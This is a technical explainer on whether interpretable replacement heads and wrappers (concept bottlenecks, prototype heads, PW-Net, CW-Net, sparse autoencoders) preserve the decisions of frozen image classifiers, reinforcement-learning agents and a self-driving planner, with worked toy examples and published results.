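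The heatmaps can also mislead about location. Software displays them by enlarging a coarse grid and laying it over the image, as if each feature vector described only the patch beneath it. Huang and colleagues point out that this may not hold in deep layers. They compared which locations resembled each other in a shallow layer of a ResNet34-based network and in a deep one. The match was only 12.4% on their scale, and it rose to 70.8% when they trained the network to keep the two layers aligned. A frozen network doesn't get that training. A bright spot on the wing shows that the feature vector there supports the class, but the information in that vector may come from elsewhere in the image.

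In the head, we can safely infer the effect of changing a feature from its weights. For example, raising the toy network's first feature by 1 always raises A's logit by 1. The same reasoning can fail for the whole network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that divide a prediction among the input features so that the contributions add up, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these contributions can be no better than random guessing for telling whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Linear models such as the head are an exception, so contributions are informative there but may not be for pixels.

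Extending an exact sum to the pixels requires a special encoder. *FaCT* (2025) uses B-cos layers, whose output for any image can be written as a weighted sum of that image's pixels. FaCT's logits are sums of concept contributions, and it can trace each concept back to the pixels. But it calculates the logits from reconstructed features, so the sums are exact for the new model, not for the original model.

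## Replacing the final layer with concepts or prototypes

The parts of an exact rewrite have to add up to the original weights, even if those weights don't split into anything that people recognize. A replacement head doesn't have to meet this requirement, so its designers can start from named concepts or typical examples and train a new final layer on top of them. However, the network's decisions are no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

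### How a post-hoc concept bottleneck works

Yuksekgonul and colleagues build their concept head in three steps, leaving the encoder frozen throughout:

1. Find a vector for each concept. Collect images that show the concept, such as stripes, and images that don't. Run both sets through the encoder and train a linear classifier to separate their embeddings. The concept vector c is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. The researchers used 50 pairs of images per concept.
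2. Score each input on each concept by projecting its embedding z onto the concept vector: s = (z·c) / ‖c‖².
3. Train a linear predictor g that turns the scores into logits, by minimizing the average over the training images of

L(g(s), y) + (λ / NK) × [α Σ|w| + (1 − α) Σw²].

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, y is the correct class, w stands for the predictor's weights, N is the number of concepts and K is the number of classes. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets its strength. With α = 0.99, nearly all of the penalty comes from the absolute values of the weights. This pushes many weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts.

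Some encoders make the first step easier. CLIP, for example, places images and text in the same embedding space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector for stripes.

The training target is the correct label y, and the original head's outputs don't appear in the loss at all.

The concepts also limit how well any new head can match the old one. Suppose the toy network has a single concept, "crest", with the vector (1, 0). The crest score is then the first feature, so the embeddings (2, 1) and (2, 3) both score 2. The original head chooses A for (2, 1), with logits of 2.5 for A and 2.0 for B, and chooses B for (2, 3), with logits of 3.5 and 4.0. A predictor that receives only the crest score has to make the same choice for both, so it will disagree with the original head on one of them, however well it is trained.

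### How close the accuracy is

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the concept head on six datasets. They also tested a hybrid version, which adds a residual:

| Dataset | Original | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects in everyday scenes) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
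| CUB (bird species) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The figures for CIFAR and CUB are accuracies, and the figure for COCO-Stuff is mean average precision. For the two skin datasets, the figure is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

The paper describes its results more favorably than these numbers support. It states that the concepts-only head matches the original on both skin datasets with as few as eight concepts. This is roughly true on HAM10000, but on ISIC the head scores 0.736 against the original's 0.821. The paper also describes performance as comparable on every dataset except CIFAR-100, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 11 percentage points.

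The "original" model was a finished classifier only in the CUB and HAM10000 experiments. For the other four datasets, the researchers trained a linear head on the frozen encoder and used it as the baseline.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy drops from 70.1% to 52.0% with the concepts-only head, so the head changes at least 18% of decisions. It could change as many as 78%, the sum of the two error rates. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the 170 concepts they used were too few to separate such similar classes. When they used CLIP to turn 527 written concepts into vectors, accuracy rose to 60.0%, still 10 points below the original.

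### The residual

The hybrid version adds a fourth step. With the concept predictor g held fixed, the researchers train another linear predictor, r, on the whole embedding. It minimizes the average of

L(g(s) + r(z), y),

so the final logits are the sum of a part that comes from the concepts and a part that doesn't.

In the toy network, suppose the concept predictor gives A one point and B half a point for each unit of the crest score. For the embedding (2, 3), A gets 2 points and B gets 1. Suppose the residual also gives A half a point and B one point for each unit of the second feature, which adds 1.5 and 3. The totals are 3.5 and 4.0, exactly as in the original network, so the model chooses B. But someone who looks only at the concepts will see the crest putting A ahead, 2 points to 1.

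If the original head is linear, a suitable residual r can always make up the difference between the concept part and the original logits, even if the concepts are meaningless. This is because both are weighted sums of the embedding's features. Setting r to the original logits minus the concept part makes the hybrid reproduce the original logits exactly, although r itself isn't expressed in named concepts. Training r on the labels instead doesn't guarantee an exact match.

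In an appendix, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how often the hybrid made the same decision as the concepts-only head on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, grouping images by the concepts-only head's confidence. The two nearly always agreed when confidence was high. The residual mostly changed low-confidence decisions, where the concepts-only head was often wrong. According to one figure caption, the residual changes predictions only to fix mistakes.

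That is reassuring about accuracy, but the overrides are not rare. On CIFAR-100, the residual raises accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, so it must change at least 16% of decisions. The concepts alone would therefore have gotten almost a quarter of the hybrid's correct answers wrong. The check also compares two new heads with each other, so it doesn't measure how often either one agrees with the original.

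In another experiment, the researchers trained models on photographs in which, for example, every table appeared with a dog, then tested them on tables without dogs. To correct the model, they set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Across ten such cases, the correction improved accuracy by 9.3 points with the concepts-only head but by only 5.8 points with the hybrid. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the residual may still contain information about the dog. The difference was much smaller in a study where 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, with average gains of 9.9 points for the concepts-only head and 9.4 for the hybrid.

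### Concept leakage

Even without a residual, concept scores can pass on information that the concept names don't describe. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes this leakage as information in a concept's representation that its intended meaning doesn't account for.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a model must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, but has concepts for only two of the ten digits, say 3 and 4. With yes-or-no labels, the model couldn't tell a 6 from a 9, since neither is a 3 or a 4. But its concept scores are probabilities. Suppose 9s tend to score 0.06 for "is a 4", because they look a little like 4s, while 6s score 0.02. The head can use this small difference to tell odd from even. Its explanation would be that the digit is odd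 because it might be a 4, even though 4 is even.

Post-hoc concept heads are vulnerable to this problem because their scores are continuous. With enough scores, a head can reconstruct the whole embedding, which is how the random concepts used by Schmalwasser and colleagues recovered the original predictions.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses one of several measures of leakage. It trains two simple classifiers to predict the class, one from the true concept labels and one from the model's concept scores. Both start with only the concepts least correlated with the class. If the classifier that uses the scores does better, the scores must contain information about the class that the labels don't. The test then adds the other concepts one at a time and averages the gaps in performance between the two classifiers.

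*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) includes an easier test to run, which compares the accuracy of a probe trained on the continuous scores with that of one trained on discretized scores, such as yes or no. In the digit example, discretizing would turn both 0.06 and 0.02 into "no" and remove the clue.

A model can get a low leakage score without using its concepts to predict the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information the predicted concepts carried about the class than the true concepts did. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image, not from its concepts. A hybrid head could also score low if its concept scores carried little extra information about the class but most of its decisions depended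 on the residual.

Concept scores can also be wrong without any leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that a concept may look different in the images used to learn it than in the images the network classifies. For instance, a "striped" concept learned from photographs of fabric may not work on birds. To check for this, they suggest training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If it succeeds easily, the concept scores are less trustworthy. The second cause is consistent mistakes in labels generated by an AI model, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together. Random mistakes do less harm because they can cancel out.

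Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, although most researchers treat it as a defect to remove. A model can't reliably recognize reptiles if "scales" isn't among its concepts, and real concept lists nearly always have gaps like this. A head without leakage must then be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes allowing leakage but training the model to perform well when a person supplies the correct value of every concept, so that corrections still work. Espinosa Zarlenga also notes that an incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain a prediction, with or without leakage.

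The argument is even stronger when the goal is to preserve decisions. If the original network relies on scales and the concept list omits them, a head without leakage will change some decisions. Leakage can restore those decisions, but the explanation will still not mention scales. A residual seems preferable because it at least keeps the unnamed contribution separate.

### KMEx: choosing the nearest prototype

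Other replacement heads explain a decision by comparing the input with typical examples. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, introduced one of the simplest, KMEx:

1. Take the embeddings of all the training images in one class and divide them into a few groups with k-means. This standard algorithm alternates between assigning each point to the nearest center and moving each center to the average of its points. The final centers are the prototypes for the class.
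2. Repeat this for every class.
3. Remove the original head. For a new input, find the prototype whose straight-line distance from the embedding is smallest, and choose its class.

A prototype is a list of numbers, so KMEx shows people the training image closest to it. The explanation for a decision is then that the input image looks like that training image.

In the toy network, suppose the prototype for class A is (4, 1) and the prototype for B is (1.5, 2). The original head puts both in the right class: it gives (4, 1) logits of 4.5 and 3.0, and (1.5, 2) logits of 2.5 and 2.75. The usual embedding, z = (2, 1), is at a distance of

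- √((2 − 4)² + (1 − 1)²) = 2.00 from A's prototype
- √((2 − 1.5)² + (1 − 2)²) ≈ 1.12 from B's prototype.

KMEx therefore chooses B, although the original head chooses A. Their decision boundaries differ. When the second feature is 1, the original head chooses A if the first feature is above 1, but KMEx chooses A only if it is above 2.55, so they disagree on every embedding in between.

Gautam and colleagues say the conversion produces "another model", which computes its predictions from prototypes that the original didn't have. They expect it to perform similarly if the encoder already separates the classes well, since few embeddings will then be close to a boundary.

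Gautam and colleagues' accuracy figures support this. They used KMEx to convert a ResNet34 on seven image datasets, with 20 prototypes per class for one dataset and five for the others. Accuracy changed most on CIFAR-10, where it fell from 85.6% to 85.3%. On two datasets, KMEx was slightly more accurate than the original. But they judge whether the predictions are faithful to the original by whether the accuracies match, which is a weak test because the CIFAR-10 accuracies are compatible with KMEx changing anywhere from 0.3% to 29.1% of decisions.

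The paper also reports KL divergences of 0.09 to 0.72 between heatmaps for KMEx and the original network, not between their predicted probabilities. The researchers calculated how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, then scaled each heatmap so that its values added up to 1 before comparing them. KMEx had lower divergences than three networks that learn their explanations during training. Gautam and colleagues expected this, because KMEx and the original share an encoder, where most of the calculation behind a heatmap takes place. Similar heatmaps don't guarantee the same decision, since the heatmaps for two heads could both highlight a bird's wing while the heads choose different species.

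KMEx does have one clear advantage over those other networks: it uses all of its prototypes. In ProtoPNet, a well-known design, 61% of the prototypes for handwritten digits were never the closest match for any training image. People looking through them would have gotten a false impression of what the network relied on.

### Newer heads for frozen encoders

Several newer designs use more elaborate heads to get better accuracy or more readable explanations.

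ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, first learns a "codebook" of typical feature vectors, with about ten entries per class as a rule of thumb. The head compares the features at each location in the image with every entry and records the best match for each entry. It then computes each logit as a weighted sum of these matches, with no negative weights, so a match can only count in favor of a class.

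The full explanation can be long, and shortening it can change the model's decisions. With one encoder, ProtoQuant classified 87.8% of bird photographs correctly using the whole codebook, but only 67.2% when the researchers kept just the ten most important entries for each class, so at least one decision in five changed. Training the head further raised accuracy to 86.1%, but this produced another model, whose decisions have to be compared with the original's separately.

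*ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) builds on DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. Its head uses a small transformer to summarize the image patches as five "image prototypes", which often correspond to parts such as a bird's wings or body. The head then compares these with learned prototypes for each class and for the background. The small transformer is hard to interpret, so the head is only partly interpretable. The head adds 8 million parameters to the smallest encoder's 21 million.

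Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, look for concepts that the encoder already represents. They use a sparse autoencoder to find recurring directions in CLIP's embeddings, then have AI models name these directions and discard the unsuitable ones. From the remaining concepts, they select a set whose text embeddings can reconstruct the image embeddings well. Each new image becomes a weighted sum of a few concepts:

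z = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ + ε.

The method discards the residual ε and trains a linear head on the rest, so the decision uses only named components. Decisions can change if ε contained information that the original head used.

Gong and colleagues write that they aim to mimic the original model's behavior, but like the other two methods, theirs trains the head to predict class labels. In their main texts, all three papers report accuracy and none reports an agreement rate. The last column below shows the range of changed decisions that is compatible with the published accuracies:

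| Head | Dataset | Baseline accuracy | New accuracy | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, Janusz and colleagues | ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 80.9% | 77.9% | 3.0–41.3% |
| ComFe, Mannix and colleagues | Stanford Cars | 81.6% | 91.1% | 9.5–27.3% |
| ComFe, Mannix and colleagues | CUB (birds) | 88.1% | 87.6% | 0.5–24.3% |
| Sparse concepts, Gong and colleagues | ImageNet | 83.9% | 84.5% | 0.6–31.6% |

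ComFe's result on cars is excellent for someone who wants a better classifier, but it means that nearly one decision in ten must differ from the baseline's. The baseline is a linear head that reads a single summary vector for the whole image, while ComFe reads the individual patches, so the two heads receive different information.

The best evidence that a concept head can stay close to the head it replaces comes from a test without any training on the task. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog." Gong and colleagues did the same with their reconstructed embeddings. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 69.73%, compared with 69.69% for ordinary CLIP, and no dataset differed by more than 0.3 points. Since the classification rule was essentially the same, this suggests that the discarded residual contained little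 that mattered, although individual predictions could still have changed in ways that left accuracy about the same.

It also doesn't show that the concept names are right. In the paper's examples of correct predictions, the leading concepts for a Tibetan terrier include a dark brown creature with black and white stripes. Tibetan terriers don't have stripes, so either the name is wrong or the concept is a strange reason for the decision.

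Counting the changed decisions would take especially little compute when both heads use the same frozen encoder, because a team can compute each embedding once and run both heads on it.

### The head's training loss changes the explanation

Explanations depend on how the head is trained, even when the encoder and the type of head are fixed. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) trained linear heads on the same frozen features with two losses. One was the usual cross-entropy loss, which applies softmax to all the logits together. The other was binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It passes each logit through a sigmoid, applies the same loss as for a linear probe, and sums the results across classes.

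To evaluate the heatmaps, they assembled grids of images from different classes and asked for an explanation of one class at a time. The score is the share of the positive evidence that falls on the correct image. They calculated the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a logit back through the network to the pixels. For four ResNet-50 encoders with different kinds of pretraining, the scores were:

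| Encoder | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of pretraining. But with two other heatmap methods, including the popular Grad-CAM, the improvement appeared consistently only for a special type of encoder.

Gairola and colleagues attribute the effect to the same ambiguity in softmax that affects class activation maps. They constructed two heads that give identical probabilities for every image but score 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid test. Both heads have the same cross-entropy loss, so training on that loss does not favor either one.

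Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, binary cross-entropy changes when every class's logit shifts by the same amount. Suppose the correct class for the toy embedding is A. Subtracting 1 from the first weight of both classes lowers A's logit from 2.5 to 0.5 and B's from 2.0 to 0. The ordinary cross-entropy loss stays at 0.47, but the binary loss falls from 2.21 to 1.17, mainly because B no longer gets a high score. Training with the binary loss therefore pushes the head toward features that are specific to one class.

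A heatmap can fall on the right object without accurately explaining the decision. If a network recognizes boats partly by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight some water, but a test that counts only evidence on the boat will give it a lower score. The grid test is less prone to this problem than tests based on object outlines, because each cell contains a whole photograph, including its background. Still, it measures only whether the evidence is in the right photograph, not whether the explanation identifies the right features.

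Switching losses also means training a new head. On a vision transformer pretrained with MoCo v3, accuracy was 76.3% with cross-entropy and 75.1% with binary cross-entropy, so the two heads disagreed on at least 1.2% of images. More complex heads can improve both accuracy and heatmaps. Replacing the linear head on DINO with three layers of a specially designed network raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and, with another heatmap method, raised the grid score from 70% to 89%. The accuracy gain also means that at least 2.5% of decisions changed, which matters to a team that has to keep its classifier's existing decisions.

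## Wrapping an agent that acts over many steps

When a replacement head changes the decision about one photograph, the next photograph stays the same. But each action by a game-playing program or a self-driving car affects the situation it faces next, so a wrapper that changes one action can change all the situations and actions that follow.

Such a program is called an agent. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the state s, and takes an action. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns this rule by trial and error. The environment gives it a numerical reward, such as points in a game, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Many policies have the same form as an image classifier with a linear head:

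π(s) = W e(s) + b,

where e is the encoder, W holds the weights of the last layer and b holds its biases. The outputs are scores for the possible actions or, in a driving game, the amounts of steering, acceleration and braking.

### How a Prototype-Wrapper Network works

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net. It explains an action by comparing the current state with example states that people chose in advance, such as a left turn in a driving game. PW-Net keeps the encoder frozen and replaces the last layer:

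1. The encoder turns the state into an embedding z.
2. For each example state, or prototype, a small trained layer turns z into a new vector.
3. A fixed formula converts the distance d between this vector and the prototype's vector into a similarity score, ln((d² + 1) / (d² + c)), where c is a small positive constant.
4. For each action, PW-Net multiplies the similarities by weights that people set by hand and adds them up.

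Suppose an agent playing Pong must move its paddle up or down, and each action has one prototype with a weight of 1. If the state is at a distance of 0.5 from the "up" prototype and 2 from the "down" prototype, then with c = 0.01 the similarities are 1.57 and 0.22. The agent moves the paddle up, and the explanation is that the state looks more like the "up" prototype.

People choose the prototypes and the final weights, so only the layers in the second step need training. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, 2023) explains that PW-Net learns by distillation, with the original agent's action as its training target. It is therefore trained to copy the agent, whereas most of the concept and prototype heads for image classifiers learn from the correct labels.

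The copy can't be exact for every embedding, because the similarity score always lies between 0 and ln(1/c), while the original's weighted sums are unbounded.

The trained layers also make the explanation less transparent than it looks. A person sees the example image, but the layer determines what counts as similar to it. If the layer for the left-turn example responds mainly to the color of the grass, a person can't tell that from the image.

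### Choosing the examples automatically

A person can easily pick out a picture of a left turn, but picking a typical state for a simulated humanoid with 17 controls is much harder. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) choose the prototypes automatically. They run the original agent, save its embeddings and actions, and group the states by their dominant action. A small network then learns to place states with the same action close together and states with different actions far apart, while taking the local shape of the data into account. It also learns one central point per action. The real state closest to that point becomes that action's prototype, and PW-Net then trains with the prototypes fixed.

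The table shows average rewards for four of the paper's six tasks. Bipedal Walker is a two-legged walking robot, and Lunar Lander is a spacecraft that has to land safely. The last two columns show results for learning the prototypes at the same time as the actions and for using k-means cluster centers as prototypes, both of which were less successful.

| Task | Original | Automatic prototypes | PW-Net | Learned with actions | k-means |
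|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.91 | 220.72 | −10.23 | −1.56 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 14.96 | 10.72 | 8.64 | −19.47 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.32 | 312.10 | 308.27 | 197.85 | −105.68 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 218.01 | 216.38 | 131.01 | −423.41 |

On the other two tasks, the rewards with automatic prototypes were within 3% of the original agent's. All of these wrappers use the same frozen encoder, yet some can barely drive, so freezing the encoder does little to preserve the agent's behavior if the new head is poor.

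Learning prototypes together with actions can work when there is no frozen agent whose decisions must be preserved. *This State Looks Like That* builds prototypes into an agent from the start of training, and the agent matches the reward of the standard version.

### Why a higher reward means a different policy

An agent's expected reward depends only on its policy and its environment. If two agents in the same environment have different expected rewards, they must have different policies.

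In Pong, the reward is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and the first to 21 wins. The original agent's average reward of 12.07 is roughly a 21–9 win, and the 14.96 with automatic prototypes is roughly 21–6. The reported margins of error are below 0.5, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The wrapped agent plays better, so it must play differently. In Car Racing, the wrapped agent leads by 1.35 points, which is less than the two figures' combined margins of error (0.85 each), so the rewards don't show whether the policy changed.

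Vamshi and Yang accept that PW-Net may act differently from the original agent. They write that the similarity scores let PW-Net "avoid completely mimicking" the original and use the original as an additional signal, along with the prototypes, to bring the agent's responses closer to human choices. This is a reasonable goal for someone who wants a good, readable agent. It is less useful for someone who wants to know why the original loses nine points a game, because the wrapped agent they would be studying loses only six.

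Equal rewards are weak evidence of equal policies, for much the same reason that equal accuracy is. Unusually, Borzillo and colleagues report both each wrapper's reward and how closely its actions match the original agent's. Actions in Car Racing are continuous, so two agents almost never take exactly the same one, and they report the average squared difference instead of an agreement rate. Their own wrapper, Shared-PW-Net, learns a pool of prototypes that several actions can share. They also tested two simpler versions of PW-Net with learned prototypes. One replaces each prototype with the nearest real state only at the end of training, and the other also does so during training.

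| Agent | Car Racing reward | Squared difference | Pong reward | Pong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 218.41 | – | 11.94 | – |
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.1% |
| Learned prototypes, replaced at the end | 112.05 | 343.80 | 8.85 | 84.8% |
| Learned prototypes, replaced during training | 111.97 | 2.88 | 9.97 | 81.7% |

In Car Racing, PW-Net and Shared-PW-Net earn almost the same reward as the original, but Shared-PW-Net's squared difference is about seven times as large as PW-Net's. The two simpler versions earn the same reward, although their squared differences are 2.88 and 343.80. One configuration of Shared-PW-Net had a difference of 4.14 and still earned 211 points. Where the errors occur presumably matters. A slight steering error does no harm on a wide, straight road but can take the car off the track on a sharp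 bend.

In Pong, PW-Net differs from the original agent on about one decision in nine. Some of these differences may be harmless, because the game has six actions for a paddle that can only move up, move down or stay still. Shared-PW-Net agrees with the original agent slightly less often than PW-Net but scores more points than both, so a team that chose between the two wrappers by reward would pick the less accurate copy.

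### How small differences accumulate

Suppose a wrapper has a 1% chance of choosing a different action at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it matches the original for a whole run of 1,000 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. Half of all runs depart from the original within 69 steps. For a 95% chance of matching all 1,000 steps, the wrapper could differ on only about one step in 20,000. In practice, disagreements tend to cluster in similar states, so more runs may escape them entirely. If the wrapper differs only at red lights, for example, a run without red lights stays the same.

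After the first different action, the wrapped agent and the original are usually in different states. A car that has turned a little more sharply has a slightly different view of the road, so its encoder produces a different embedding. From then on, the two agents' actions can differ even if the wrapped agent always chooses what the original would choose in the same state. The wrapped agent may also reach states that the original never visited, for which it has no training examples.

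Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show how bad this can get. Suppose a run has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the original on an average share p of the states that the original visits. Then

expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the original + T²p.

Until the copy first takes a different action, its run looks like one of the original's. The chance of a different action at any one step is p on average, so the chance of at least one during the run is at most Tp. After its first different action, the copy might incur the maximum cost of 1 at every step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Tp by T gives the bound T²p.

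The cost of a step can be any quantity between 0 and 1, so we can set it to 1 when the copy's action differs from what the original would do in the same state, and to 0 otherwise. The original's cost is then zero, and the bound limits the expected number of changed decisions. A 1% disagreement rate means about 10 changed decisions across 1,000 unrelated photographs, but for a run of 1,000 steps the bound is 10,000, which is uninformative because the run has only 1,000 decisions. If the disagreement rate p is one in 10,000, the bound is 100, and doubling the length of the run raises it to 400.

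The bound covers the worst case, in which a single different action ruins the rest of the run. In many environments, a different action does less damage. Suppose a wrapped car drifts 1 cm further to the left at each step than the original would. If nothing corrects the drift, the car is 10 meters off after 1,000 steps. If the policy also steers back by 10% of the offset at each step, the offset levels off at about 10 cm. The bound also limits only how much worse the copy can do, so the copy may do better than the original, as the wrappers in Pong did.

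The rate p is measured in states that the original agent reaches, but the wrapped agent may reach different ones. A better test is to run the wrapped agent and compare its action at every step with the one the original would have taken. This counts disagreements in the states that the wrapped agent reaches. Neighboring steps are similar, so the test needs many separate runs, not just many steps.

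The same idea can improve training. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, which repeatedly lets the copy act, records the expert's preferred action in each state the copy reaches, and retrains the copy on all the data so far. If the expert can recover from a mistake with limited loss of reward, the total reward the copy loses relative to the expert can then grow in proportion to T instead of T². Labeling all these states is tedious for a human expert, but a frozen network can label as many as needed. DAgger can't make up for a component that is too simple for the task. VIPER, which uses a version of DAgger to turn policies into decision trees, averaged −423 on Lunar Lander in tests by Vamshi and Yang, compared with 215 for the original policy.

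### Wrapping a self-driving car

CW-Net, the self-driving module from MIT and Motional, extends PW-Net from individual examples to types of situation. The original planner generates several paths, turns each one into an embedding, and scores each path on how closely it resembles human driving (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*). The car follows the highest-scoring path.

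CW-Net freezes the original planner except for its scoring layer, which it replaces with two new layers. One calculates how strongly each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", applies to a path. The other calculates the path's score from these concepts alone. Training uses scenario labels as the targets for the concepts and the original planner's chosen path as the target for the scores.

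In closed-loop simulation, a car's own movements determine what it encounters next, so differences between the two planners can accumulate. The wrapped planner's driving metrics were all within 1% of the original's in this test. That is good evidence that it drives about as well, but it doesn't show how often the two planners choose different paths.

CW-Net's concepts were much less accurate than the driving. It detected 77% of the concepts that were present, but only 23% of those it reported were correct. A concept can therefore influence the car even when its name doesn't describe the scene.

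This happened on a test course, where the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a high probability of "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again, and the concept's probability rose by a similar amount. Kenny and colleagues call this explanation causally faithful to the underlying planner. It is certainly tied to the wrapped planner, because that planner's scores come only from the concepts. The direct way to check whether the original planner would also have stopped there is to drive the same route with the original scoring layer.

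In a test with a cyclist, the car always stopped safely, but the probability of the concept "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The team later found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. The original planner has the same gap, because the inputs are the same with or without CW-Net. Tomov (2026) states in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. This case contradicts that statement, which holds only for braking that the planner itself chooses.

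### What the user studies measured

Prototype and concept wrappers are meant to help people anticipate what an agent will do. Kenny, Tucker and Shah found in a user study that PW-Net led to better-calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanations or no explanation.

Vamshi and Yang tested their automatic prototypes on two groups of 25 people. Both groups saw the same 20 scenes from Car Racing and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, where the agent drove safely. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, where the agent failed. One group saw the prototypes, while the other was told that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available.

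The groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary scenes. In the modified scenes, the people with prototypes were more likely to expect failure, while the others tended to overestimate safety. Some of this difference may come from the instructions, since hearing about millions of simulations could make people more confident. Participants rated the human-chosen prototypes as slightly more representative of their actions, except for acceleration, where the ratings were about the same.

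The online study of CW-Net, with 120 participants, recreated the two situations above and a third, in which the car got stuck near parked vehicles and the driver blamed a pickup zone. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first impression. Their average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference. However, an explanation that names a different cause would probably lower agreement with the driver even if it were false. The road tests are stronger evidence because the team changed the scene and watched what the car did.

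None of these studies tests whether the wrapper preserved the original agent's behavior. A participant who notices that no prototype contains a red obstacle can guess that the car will struggle with one, but that guess would be right for many agents trained on the ordinary track, including two that steer differently at every bend. People can also learn to predict a wrapped agent very well after it has drifted far from the original, because they are learning about the wrapped agent.

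Predicting failures remains useful to a safety driver, who deals with the wrapped car rather than the original. A team that wants to apply the lessons to the original would still need to start both agents from the same states and record where each one fails. If the wrapped car crashes at an obstacle that the original avoids, a correct prediction of that crash would be wrong for the original.

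## Interpretable modules inserted inside the network

The main interpretable modules inserted between frozen layers are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers use mostly to study language models. Such a module can make the network drift from the original within a single decision, because each layer works on the previous layer's output. A wrapped agent can drift in a similar way across decisions, because each action changes the situation it faces next.

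### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To describe an activation h with a few features from its dictionary, a sparse autoencoder works in two steps:

a = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Da + c

E and D are matrices of trained weights, and b and c are lists of trained constants. Each entry of a is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of D is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero; in the TopK version, for example, it keeps only the k largest. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², and versions without a fixed k also penalize active features. A natural language autoencoder works on the same principle, but uses text in place of a.

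In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 features for activations of 768 numbers, with about 32 features active per token. A person can look through 32 features, but such a tight limit usually leaves some reconstruction error.

The toy network shows what this can cost. Suppose a sparse autoencoder for its embeddings has two features, with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The embedding (2, 1) is exactly 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6). If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder keeps the stronger one and outputs ĥ = (1.2, 1.6). From this, the head would compute

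- A: 1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 2.0
- B: 1.2 × 0.5 + 1.6 × 1 = 2.2

and choose B. The weaker feature was the one that put A ahead.

If the autoencoder runs beside the network, the head still receives (2, 1) and chooses A, and ĥ is just an imperfect description. If the head receives ĥ instead, the decision changes, even though the original weights are all unchanged.

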